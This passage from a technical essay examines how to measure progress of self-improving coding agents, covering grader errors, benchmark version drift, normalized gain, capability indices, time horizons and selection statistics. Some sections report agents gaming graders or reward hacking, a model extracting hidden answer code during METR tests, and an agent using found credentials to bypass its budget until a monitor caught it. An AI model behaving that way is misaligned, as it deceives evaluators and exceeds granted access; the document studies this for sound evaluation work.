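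Outsiders also have to take a private suite's quality largely on trust. Cognition advertises 81% fewer grading errors than other leading suites, but in the same announcement it gives 81% as the reduction in wrongly accepted solutions compared with SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders can't tell which of these two different claims is right without access to the tasks.

Language models could make graders cheaper to produce, but they aren't yet reliable enough to replace carefully built ones. Zhang and colleagues had a model write graders without seeing a solution, then compared their verdicts with those of official graders that had passed a series of checks. Their best system's agreement with the official graders was 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The generated graders erred mostly by rejecting correct solutions.

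### Why a self-improvement loop makes errors worse

Grading errors do less harm in a comparison of two agents that nobody has tuned to the suite than in a self-improvement loop. If a task rejects all correct patches, both agents fail it, and the comparison becomes slightly less sensitive. A self-improvement loop also keeps changes that raise the score by exploiting errors, as in the earlier example of an agent whose wrong answers became more persuasive to a judge.

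On SWE-bench Verified, recalling known fixes could raise an agent's score more than a real gain in skill would. Suppose an agent fails all 82 faulty tasks and solves 70% of the other 418. A change that raises the 70% to 80% adds about 42 passes, or 8.4 points. Prompting the base model to recall the names that developers used in their fixes could add up to 82 passes, or 16.4 points, without improving the agent's skill. If it added that many, a loop that had to choose between the two changes by score would keep the prompt.

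Grader error rates measured on ordinary attempts do not reliably predict what a self-improvement loop will exploit. DeepSWE's graders accepted very few wrong solutions in Datacurve's sample, but a loop that tried hundreds of changes might find one that makes the agent stop early on the 36 tasks where incomplete work passes. That change would save time without losing any passes.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured something similar within single tasks. They gave agents 30 large programming jobs, such as building a database, with tests for each feature that the agents could run as often as they liked. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together. The gap is

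$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each *s* is the share of tests passed. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's hidden score was 43 to 48 points lower under all three search methods that the researchers tried. More search didn't reliably close the gap. Codex had its largest gap with a method that always kept the version with the best visible score, although OpenCode did better with that method than with one that explored several branches.

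Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent raises the measured score without achieving the real goal, but that description is too strong for some cases. An agent that honestly tries to build a database and makes mistakes where the features meet will also have a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits ordinary bugs as well as gaming. Whatever the cause, a loop that selects on the visible score can't distinguish a working database from one that only passes the visible tests.

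Retraining can build grading errors into the base model. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-Gym, a set of repair tasks for training, in which two families of AI models looked for tests that were too strict. To confirm each suspected fault, a coding agent had to write a patch that followed the task description and show that the tests rejected it. The audit found overly strict tests in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%, and both families agreed on 963 of them. A model rewarded by these tests gets no reward for many valid fixes, and may learn to guess what the original developer wrote.

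Researchers who build their own loops can add errors that the suite never had. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a study of repeated refinement, needed about 6,600 evaluations, too many to run one at a time through the official SWE-bench grader, so its researchers wrote their own grader. The paper reports that this grader failed the known-correct patch on 23 of the first 50 tasks. The researchers traced the failures to their own software and fixed them before using the results. A loop running on the faulty version could have raised its score just by finding ways around these errors.

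Agents can exploit their scoring less often as a self-improvement loop continues. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a loop that kept the feedback an agent used while working on a task separate from the grade that decided which agents survived. When successive versions were tested on 38 held-out cases of writing fast code for graphics chips, later versions exploited the scoring less often. The researchers couldn't tell which changes were responsible, and the result comes from a single line of descent on one kind of task. But it is evidence that keeping the feedback separate from the grade can help, or at least that a loop can get better scores without more cheating.

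A developer who is suspicious of a gain needs to audit only the tasks whose results changed, because the others add nothing to the difference between the old and new agents' scores. If a change raises the score on a 500-task suite by eight percentage points and few tasks newly fail, about 40 newly passed tasks account for the gain. The developer can read those patches, check whether each one does what the task description asks, and look in the agent's records for details it could only have known from the published fix.

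## Comparing scores taken months or years apart

Two scores reported under the same suite name can come from different tests. Between a run in March and another in October, the suite's makers may replace some tasks, and the people running it may change the harness, the token limit or the machines. The difference between the scores then reflects these changes as well as any improvement in the agent.

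### What changes under one suite name

Some changes in test conditions barely affect scores, while others affect them more than most improvements to an agent do. Most of these figures come from studies described earlier.

| What differs | Comparison | Difference in score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite version | SWE-2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4 | 65.5 points | Cognition |
| Harness | Devstral-2 in two harnesses | 28.6 points | Bjarnason and colleagues |
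| Budget | 20 or 200 tool calls for each Project Euler problem | 25 points | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| Attempts | pass@1 or pass@5 | 18.5 points | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Internet access | Published fixes available or blocked | 15.6 points | Dan and colleagues |
| Machines | Most or least generous set-up | 6 points | Anthropic |
| Tasks left out | GPT-5 mini on 484 or 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 0.1 points | Epoch AI |

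People tend to publish such effects when they are large, so these figures aren't typical. But any of the first five could raise a score from 30% to 45% with no change to the agent.

Several test conditions often change together. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and retested the most important models. The same models scored significantly higher, but the retest doesn't show how much each change contributed. A reader who compared an older model's 2025 score with a newer model's score from the new set-up would credit the newer model with gains that came partly from the upgrade. Epoch AI gave the new set-up its own version number and removed older results from its default graph, which is the right way to handle such a break.

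Developers have also left out different tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its machines. Leaving them out can change a score by at most 3.2 points, and the effect is probably much smaller, because agents had already solved 11 of the 16 in other tests.

Harness effects are harder to allow for because they differ from model to model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models in several harnesses. On GAIA, a suite for general-purpose assistants, one change of harness helped some models and hurt others. On most suites, the ranking of the models changed substantially with the harness. In the most extreme cases, a different harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

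A new harness doesn't always matter, though. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and found that neither Claude Code nor Codex did better than METR's default harnesses.

Even the model behind a name can change. Some providers pass a task to another model if the first one refuses it on safety grounds, and Artificial Analysis warns that this behaviour may change over time. It publishes how often providers switched models this way during its tests.

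### Equal rises and the normalized gain

Even under identical conditions, equal rises don't always mean equal progress. An agent that goes from 30% to 40% has eliminated one seventh of its failures, while one that goes from 85% to 95% has eliminated two thirds. The normalized gain measures this share:

$$g = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{\text{maximum} - \text{before}}$$

Meng and colleagues use it in RSIGym, published in October 2026, where a research agent tries to improve a separate target made up of a model and a harness. The agent can order training runs, buy training examples from a stronger model, test the target and rent computing time. The platform charges each service to the agent's budget.

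In the main experiment, six research agents started from the same base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, and the same minimal harness. They could change the training data, the training settings and the harness, and had $500 for each of five suites. The platform then tested each submitted system three times on every task. Claude Opus 5 achieved the best overall result:

| Suite | Tasks | Before | After | Rise in points | Normalized gain |
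|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 17.67% | 50.33% | 32.7 | 0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 10.49% | 26.97% | 16.5 | 0.18 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 31.67% | 97.78% | 66.1 | 0.97 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 100 | 51.33% | 83.33% | 32.0 | 0.66 |
| SkillsBench (science, office and finance tasks) | 37 | 1.65% | 21.21% | 19.6 | 0.20 |

For SWE-bench Verified, the normalized gain is (50.33 − 17.67) / (100 − 17.67), or 0.40. For AIME it is (97.78 − 31.67) / (100 − 31.67), or 0.97. The average over the five suites, which Meng and colleagues call the RSI-Index, is 0.4809. SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond rose by nearly the same number of points, but the normalized gain is higher on GPQA because the target started with fewer failures there.

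The before-and-after comparison is fair because both tests used the same tasks and the same number of attempts. Comparing the results with other published scores is riskier. The SWE-bench Verified score comes from a random sample of 100 of the suite's 500 tasks, and the sampled tasks may be somewhat easier or harder than the rest. The research agents also had access to the tasks while they worked, and each result comes from a single run. Meng and colleagues say they measured gains within individual runs and have not yet tested whether the improved systems would do better in later improvement cycles.

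The research budget also has to match when people compare results from such loops. Meng and colleagues doubled it to $1,000 for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on two suites. Three of the four scores rose, but Opus 5's Terminal-Bench score fell by six points. With one run each, luck could explain the differences.

A budget also has to be enforceable. In another run, Opus 5 found credentials in its container that let it query about 14 models without spending any of its budget. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run and excluded it. Opus 5 had used only about six cents' worth of model time, but a longer run could have used far more.

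### Where the normalized gain misleads

If the old agent already scores 100%, the normalized gain is undefined, because it divides by the room left for improvement, which is zero. Just below 100%, it is unstable. If an agent scores 98% with one attempt at each of 100 tasks, one more pass gives a normalized gain of 0.5, and one more failure gives −0.5. For an agent that starts at 30%, one task changes the result by only 0.014. Losses from a score near 100% can also look very large. A fall from 98% to 90% gives −4, and results on SelfImprove-Bench include negative and extreme values.

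Normalized gains from successive rounds can't be added. An agent whose score rises from 20% to 60% and then to 80% has a normalized gain of 0.5 in each round but 0.75 overall.

The formula also needs the right maximum. OpenAI's audit implies a fair maximum of about 84% for SWE-bench Verified, which would make Opus 5's gain about 0.49 instead of 0.40. Agents do pass some of the faulty tasks, so the best figure is probably between the two.

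Another way to correct for the ceiling is to compare log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score. Gundlach and colleagues use log-odds because a one-point rise near saturation often represents a larger gain in ability than one near the middle. A rise from 94% to 95% increases the log-odds almost five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.

On the log-odds scale, Opus 5's gains on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond are nearly equal, at 1.55 and 1.56. SkillsBench has the second-largest gain, at 2.78, but its normalized gain is the second smallest, so which suite improved more depends on the scale. Normalized gain is the natural choice for judging how many failures remain, while log-odds are better suited to estimating an underlying ability.

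Both measures can still favour tasks on which an agent starts badly, if the first improvements on them are easy. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a small model on those of its own programs that an exact checker had accepted. To test whether the model had improved most on its weakest kind of task, Strozzi compared the normalized gain on those tasks with the gain on an easy kind and on another kind where the model also started low. The second comparison is needed because a low start alone could explain a larger gain than on the easy tasks.

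### Linking suites through shared models

When a suite becomes saturated, researchers can continue the series on a harder one if they can put both on a common scale. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, does this for students who took different exams. A common version of the model is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where *P* is the chance of success, *C* is the test-taker's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is a slope that controls how quickly success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If every question has the same slope, this becomes the Rasch model. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* gives it special status, partly because the total score then contains all the information about ability that the answers provide.

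The same formula can describe a model's average score on a whole suite. Suppose that two suites both have a slope of 1, and set the old suite's difficulty at 0:

| Model | Score on old suite | Score on new suite | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| X | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Z | not tested | 73% | 3 |

Results on the old suite put X's ability at 1 and Y's at 2. Y scores 50% on the new suite, so that suite's difficulty must also be 2, which is consistent with X's score of 27%. Z scores 73% on the new suite, so its ability is one unit above the suite's difficulty, at 3. Z is therefore three units ahead of W, although they have no suite in common, and should score about 95% on the old suite.

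The result depends on X and Y. Suppose both had memorized some of the old suite's answers, and would have scored only 50% and 73% without them. Their abilities would then be 0 and 1, the new suite's difficulty would be 1, and Z's ability would be 2. Contamination of the old suite would have inflated the estimate of Z's ability by one unit, even though Z never took the old suite.

The shared models also have to take the old suite before it is saturated. A model that scores 99% has an ability 4.6 units above the suite's difficulty, and one that scores 99.5% is 5.3 units above. A test with 100 tasks can't reliably distinguish those scores, but the 0.7-unit difference would carry over to the new suite.

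### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 suites, estimating every model's ability and every suite's difficulty and slope together. Epoch AI now uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166, mentioned earlier, is 16 points above GPT-5's.

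The same rise in ECI corresponds to different score gains on different suites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two suites of equal difficulty. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a suite of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steeper slope.

The index predicts scores fairly well. In the data of Ho and colleagues, it explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on suites with more than 25 scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) used a similar model to put 40 measures from Artificial Analysis on one scale, and the results had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.99 with the company's own index. This suggests that the exact method of combining scores matters little, but it is weak evidence that either the scale or the company's index measures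 ability, because both use many of the same scores.

The ECI's main weakness is that it gives each model a single ability score. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the method predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. This is a serious problem for tracking a self-improving agent, which may improve at only one skill. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which help if the skill is broad enough.

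The data have weaknesses too. Some scores come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones or train models to do well on particular suites. Models may also have used different harnesses, so a higher score may reflect a better harness rather than a better model. Ho and colleagues add that splitting a suite into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions. They also suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of new suites on which few models have scored well.

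Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds data, so a model's value can change even if the model isn't retested. When comparing an old agent with a new one, both values should come from the same edition. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, so its developer must find four suites that are neither saturated nor far too hard for it.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, which some people expect if AI systems begin to automate AI research. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also indicated an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, so a positive result would only be a reason to look for other evidence.

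### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. The horizon isn't how long the model can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

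METR fits a curve to each model's results:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* is the slope. The equation is the item response formula with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

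Time is easier to understand than ECI points, and researchers can add tasks to the suite even if no model has taken both the old and new versions. But the choice of tasks still matters a great deal, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows. METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, switched to different testing software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
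|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-5's horizon divided by GPT-4's | 16 | 59 |

Comparing GPT-4's earlier estimate with GPT-5's new one would give a third answer, 25. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance, and only a little to the software. Its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That is about 20% shorter, which means growth is about 26% faster, although METR describes it as 20% faster progress.

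In March, METR (2026) examined how much the results also depend on the analysis. Correcting a mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the whole suite but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone. When METR counted all the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 12-hour estimate fell to nine hours. Better results lowered the estimate because occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

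Human times are uncertain too. METR had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had to estimate the rest.

The suite is now too easy for the strongest models, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust.

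The ECI could in principle continue the series, because when Epoch AI launched it, a five-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, GPT-6 Astra's 16-point lead over GPT-5 would imply a horizon of about 33 hours, but this can't be checked with METR's suite.

### Running the old agent again

A developer can avoid most of these problems by testing the old and new agents together. A minimal protocol would be:

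1. Save the old agent, including its exact model version or weights, prompts, memory and code.
2. Test both agents on the same tasks from one version of the suite.
3. Give them the same machines, internet access and limits on time, tokens and tool calls.
4. Use the same number of attempts, the same grader and the same rule for cheating.
5. Alternate the two agents' attempts, so that a change at the model's provider affects both.
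6. Publish both new scores with the settings and the cost of each agent.

The report should include what each agent spent, because agents given the same limits can spend different amounts. The new agent may score higher by using most of a budget that the old one hardly touched. That can still be an improvement, but a buyer would want to know about the extra cost.

If the agent has rewritten its harness, each version should run in its own harness, because the harness is part of what changed. Only the conditions outside the agent should be identical. If the weights have changed as well, the developer can test all four combinations of old and new weights and harness. Suppose the old agent scores 30%, new weights in the old harness score 33%, old weights in the new harness score 38%, and the new agent scores 45%. The new weights alone add three points and the new harness alone adds eight, while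 the other four points of the gain appear only when the two are combined.

Sometimes the old agent is no longer available. METR estimated new horizons for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer public. In that case, the developer can run a third agent under both the old and new conditions and subtract the change in its score from the measured gain. This correction assumes that the new conditions affect all agents alike, but METR's update raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered GPT-4's by 57%. The correction is therefore too rough to support a claim about a gain of a few points.

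## Chance and selection in agents that rewrite themselves

Even when an old and a new agent run side by side under the same conditions, their scores can differ by chance. Self-improvement loops make this worse because they test many versions and report the best one. The gains reported for the systems that made code suites a measure of self-improvement are mostly large, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them, though it can still make a gain look much larger than it is.

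### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove such things about an agent built on a language model, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their program starts from one simple coding agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. It then goes through these steps 80 times, without ever changing the base model's weights:

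1. Choose a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far.
2. Have a language model study a task that the parent failed and propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on a few tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code.

The choice of parent is random but weighted. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight

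$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has one child has a weight of 0.25. One that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so the program is about five times as likely to choose the first. Weak agents stay in the archive because a change that lowers the score can still lead to a better agent later. The best agent on SWE-bench Verified had two ancestors that scored below their parents.

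In the second step, the language model receives the agent's code, the record of its failed attempt and the hidden tests for that task. Its instructions rule out changes that would help with only one bug report or project. But these tasks still guide the changes, so the agent's score on them doesn't measure its performance on new tasks.

Many of the resulting changes were ones a human programmer might have made. Later versions could view part of a file, replace a single passage, and try again if a patch was empty or changed only test files.

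To save money, the program tests agents in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, a new agent attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140. On Polyglot, the suite of short programming exercises, an agent that solves over 40% of a first set of 10 tasks moves on to a set of 50.

The best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 search tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full suite.

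Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) had earlier tried a simpler loop, SICA, in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. SICA ranks agents by benchmark score (half the weight), cost (a quarter) and speed (a quarter), and the best agent so far always writes the next version. Over 15 rounds, its score on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. The researchers note that their five-minute time limit may have lowered the starting score, and that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper editing.

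| System | Suite | Tasks used in the search | Tasks behind the final score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified | 60, plus 140 for the leading agents | The same 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 50 | All 225, including those 50 | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SICA | SWE-bench Verified | 50 | The same 50 | 17% | 53% |

Each of these final scores includes tasks that were also used in the search. The greater the overlap, the more the search can inflate the score. If luck and practice added seven points to the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on the 60 search tasks, they would add only about two points to its score on all 200. The same gain would add the full seven points to SICA's score, because all 50 of its tasks were used in the search.

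### Standard errors and shared tasks

If an agent attempts *n* randomly chosen tasks once each, and its true pass rate is *p*, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate.

| True pass rate | SE with 50 tasks | SE with 200 tasks | SE with 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.5 points | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |
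| 50% | 7.1 points | 3.5 points | 2.2 points |

An agent that can solve half of all such tasks could easily score from 36% to 64% on 50 of them. SICA's scores varied by about that much, with 44%, 27% and 53% in rounds 12, 13 and 14. The change in round 13 may have been a bad one, but luck alone quite often makes two separate scores in this range differ by nine or ten points.

Averages therefore summarize the run better than its peak of 53%. SICA's first four versions averaged 17.5% and its last four 43.8%. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so the agent did improve on those 50 tasks.

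The standard error includes two kinds of chance variation, because the sample may contain unusually easy tasks and the agent may happen to solve more tasks than it usually does. Running the agent again on the same tasks reduces only the second kind. In 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found that a single agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's choices as predictable as possible.

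That makes small gains expensive to confirm. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of how much coding agents vary between runs, cites the estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36. The usual formula for the number of runs of each agent gives the same figures:

$$m = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

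Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the gain. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With σ at 1.5 points, *m* is 8.8 for a two-point gain and 35.3 for a one-point gain. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, and 36 runs per version is impractical for a loop that tests 80 versions.

Giving both agents the same tasks makes the difference between their scores considerably less noisy. A task that both pass or both fail adds nothing to that difference, however easy or hard it is. If *q* is the share of tasks that only one agent passes, Δ is the difference in pass rates and *n* is the number of tasks, the standard error of the difference is √((*q* − Δ²)/*n*).

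Suppose the old agent passes 60 of 200 tasks and the new one passes 72, a gain of six percentage points. If each agent took a separate set of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 4.7 points, and the gain could well be luck. Now suppose both took the same 200 tasks. The new agent passed 20 that the old one failed, and failed 8 that the old one passed. They disagree on 28 tasks, so *q* is 0.14 and the standard error is 2.6 points, less than half the gain. Using the same tasks gives no benefit if the agents' results are so erratic that they disagree as often as two unrelated agents would.

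### The best of thirty equal agents

Suppose a loop produces 30 versions of an agent, all with a true pass rate of 30%, and tests each on 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is then 6.5 percentage points. The expected maximum of 30 standard normal draws is 2.04, so by the calculation used earlier for a loop of useless changes, the expected best score is about 30 + 2.04 × 6.5, or 43%.

With 200 tasks the expected best score is about 37%, and with 500 it is about 34%. These figures assume that the versions' errors are independent. When all 30 versions attempt the same 50 tasks, an easy or hard set of tasks shifts all their scores together, so chance produces smaller differences between them. If half the variance comes from the choice of tasks, the expected best score is about 39% instead of 43%.

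The same arithmetic shows that luck can't account for the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise on SWE-bench Verified. About 41 of its 80 new agents could still edit code. If all 41 had been exactly as good as the first agent, the best would have scored about 31% on 60 tasks. The reported score was 50.0% on 200 tasks.

In practice, many changes make an agent worse, which strengthens the selection effect. Suppose a change lowers the true pass rate by 6.5 points, and the comparison with the old version has a standard error of 6.5 points. The loop will keep this change about 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured score will rise by 3.4 points on average.

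*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect by scoring every version on 600 questions the loop never used. Small language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type and solving GSM8K problems, and kept a rewrite if it scored better. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites were better than the instructions they would have replaced.

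In a second study, whose design Hu and Tang registered in advance, a loop that used 16 questions for selection finished with a score on those questions 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was one to five points. The models rewrote a paragraph of instructions rather than a whole coding agent, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But the gap has the same cause in coding agents, and many coding loops select on about 50 tasks, much closer to 16 than to 256.

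Among coding agents, the clearest example comes from Fu and colleagues, whose earlier search on terminal tasks was described above. They also ran a version of the search that chose agents by score alone. Its best agent passed 19 of the 50 search tasks, compared with 14 for the starting agent, but both averaged 26 passes in three runs on all 89 tasks.

### Fifty tasks inside the 225

Fu and colleagues presented their system, SIFT, in September 2026. SIFT's search score on Polyglot rose from 16% to 38% in 30 rounds, with the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B attempting the tasks. The best agent scored 31.1% on all 225 tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

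The 50 search tasks are a subset of the full set of 225 that they describe as reserved for "held-out final evaluation", so 22% of the final test is tasks that the search used. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot test has the same overlap. Only the other 175 tasks are held out, and neither paper's headline results include a separate score for them.

Subtracting an agent's passes on the search tasks from its total gives an estimate of its passes on the other tasks. SIFT's best agent passed 70 of the 225 tasks. If its 38% score on the search tasks means it passed 19 of them, it passed 51 of the others. The same calculation works for the starting agents and for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

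| | 50 search tasks | Other 175 tasks (estimate) | All 225 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, before | 14.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, after | 38.0% | 28.6% | 30.7% |
| SIFT, before | 16.0% | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| SIFT, after | 38.0% | 29.1% | 31.1% |

On tasks outside the search, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained about 14 points instead of 24, and SIFT gained about 8 instead of 22. These estimates assume each agent did as well on the search tasks in the final test as during the search. If the 38% was partly luck, the agents probably passed fewer of those tasks in the final test and more of the others, so the true gains may be somewhat larger.

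The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain of 14 points is more than three standard errors, so it is hard to dismiss as chance. SIFT's gain of 8 points has a standard error of 4.6 points if one ignores that both agents took the same tasks, which suggests a real improvement but doesn't establish one. Publishing the results for each of the 175 tasks would show more clearly how much of the gain is real, without new runs.

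Small differences between systems are even less informative. SIFT scored 31.1% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related search, scored 30.5%, a difference of between one and two tasks out of 225.

### What full testing costs, and a cheaper judge

Researchers test agents on small samples of tasks during the search because testing is expensive. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, even with staged tests. Testing all 80 new agents once on all 500 tasks would take 40,000 attempts. At around $2 each, roughly what Robeyns and colleagues paid, that would cost about $80,000. Their run cost about $7,000.

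SIFT replaces some of this testing with a language model's judgment. A new agent first attempts four tasks, to catch changes that break it completely. The language model, which is not shown the tasks or the results, then compares the new agent's code with that of up to ten strong earlier agents, one pair at a time, and picks the agent that looks more likely to do well.

The program turns these verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength θ such that

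$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}$$

An agent of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. The ranking is useful for choosing which agents to test next and which to develop further, even before their test results are available.

Ten comparisons cost 44 cents with GPT-5.4 as judge. A test on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6 when the agent runs on OpenAI's o3-mini. One search with this judge and agent model produced 20 new agents for $87, including $16 for the judge. Testing all 20 on those tasks would alone have cost about $120.

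The two searches used different suites and models, and Polyglot exercises are much smaller than repair tasks, so the judge does not account for the whole difference between $22,000 and $87. Fu and colleagues also found that most of SIFT's speedup came from writing new agents while earlier ones were still being tested.

The judge's rankings also contain errors. On Polyglot, its ranking of 50 agents had a correlation of 0.68 with their test scores when it read complete files, but only 0.40 when it read lists of changes. On terminal tasks, GPT-5.4 and the weaker GPT-5 ranked agents about equally well overall, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.71. But among GPT-5's five top-ranked agents, which are the ones a developer has to choose between, it ordered pairs correctly only half the time, no better than chance.

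Repeated tests would average out luck, but asking the judge again won't necessarily help, because some of its errors are consistent. Fu and colleagues noticed that it tended to favor cautious changes over new mechanisms, a bias that averaging repeated verdicts would not remove.

The judge is still useful because its errors are mostly unrelated to chance in the scores on the 50 tasks. An agent that does well with both the judge and the tests is less likely to be a fluke than one that does well with only one of them. In the terminal search, the top-scoring agent had a new checking routine that was switched off by default. The judge found this in the code, but it was not apparent from the test score.

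To test what the judge adds, Fu and colleagues took the two top agents from a search with the judge and two from a search without it, and ran each three more times on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The starting agent had scored 40.0% in its only run.

| Agent | Score during the search | Average of three new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's first choice | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Judge's second choice | 55.0% | 53.3% |
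| Highest score, no judge | 51.7% | 42.2% |
| Tied for second-highest score, no judge | 48.3% | 51.1% |

Fu and colleagues include the search score in their averages, which raises the third agent's average to 44.6%. It is better to leave that score out, because the agent was listed on the basis of it. The search without the judge found a good agent, but the score ranked a much weaker one above it. Even the judge ranked its top two agents in the wrong order, although the four-point gap between them could be chance.

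It makes sense to use such a judge to decide what to test, but not what to report. In SIFT, the judge was also a stronger model than the one attempting the tasks, so part of any gain should be credited to an outside model rather than to the agent improving itself.

### How a held-out set wears out

Held-out tasks are a fair test only while nobody uses the results to choose anything. Suppose a developer runs ten searches, tests each winner once on 200 held-out tasks and publishes the highest score. If all ten winners have a true pass rate of 30%, the published score will be about 35% on average. This happens even if no agent practised on the held-out tasks, because the developer chose the score that gained most from chance.

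Selection on a benchmark can also happen across a whole field. Several research groups have reported results on the same 225 Polyglot tasks, and later groups build on whichever method did best. In effect, this is a slow self-improvement loop with Polyglot as its selection set. Reading individual failures makes a task set less reliable as a test sooner than looking only at the total score does, because each failure can suggest a specific change.

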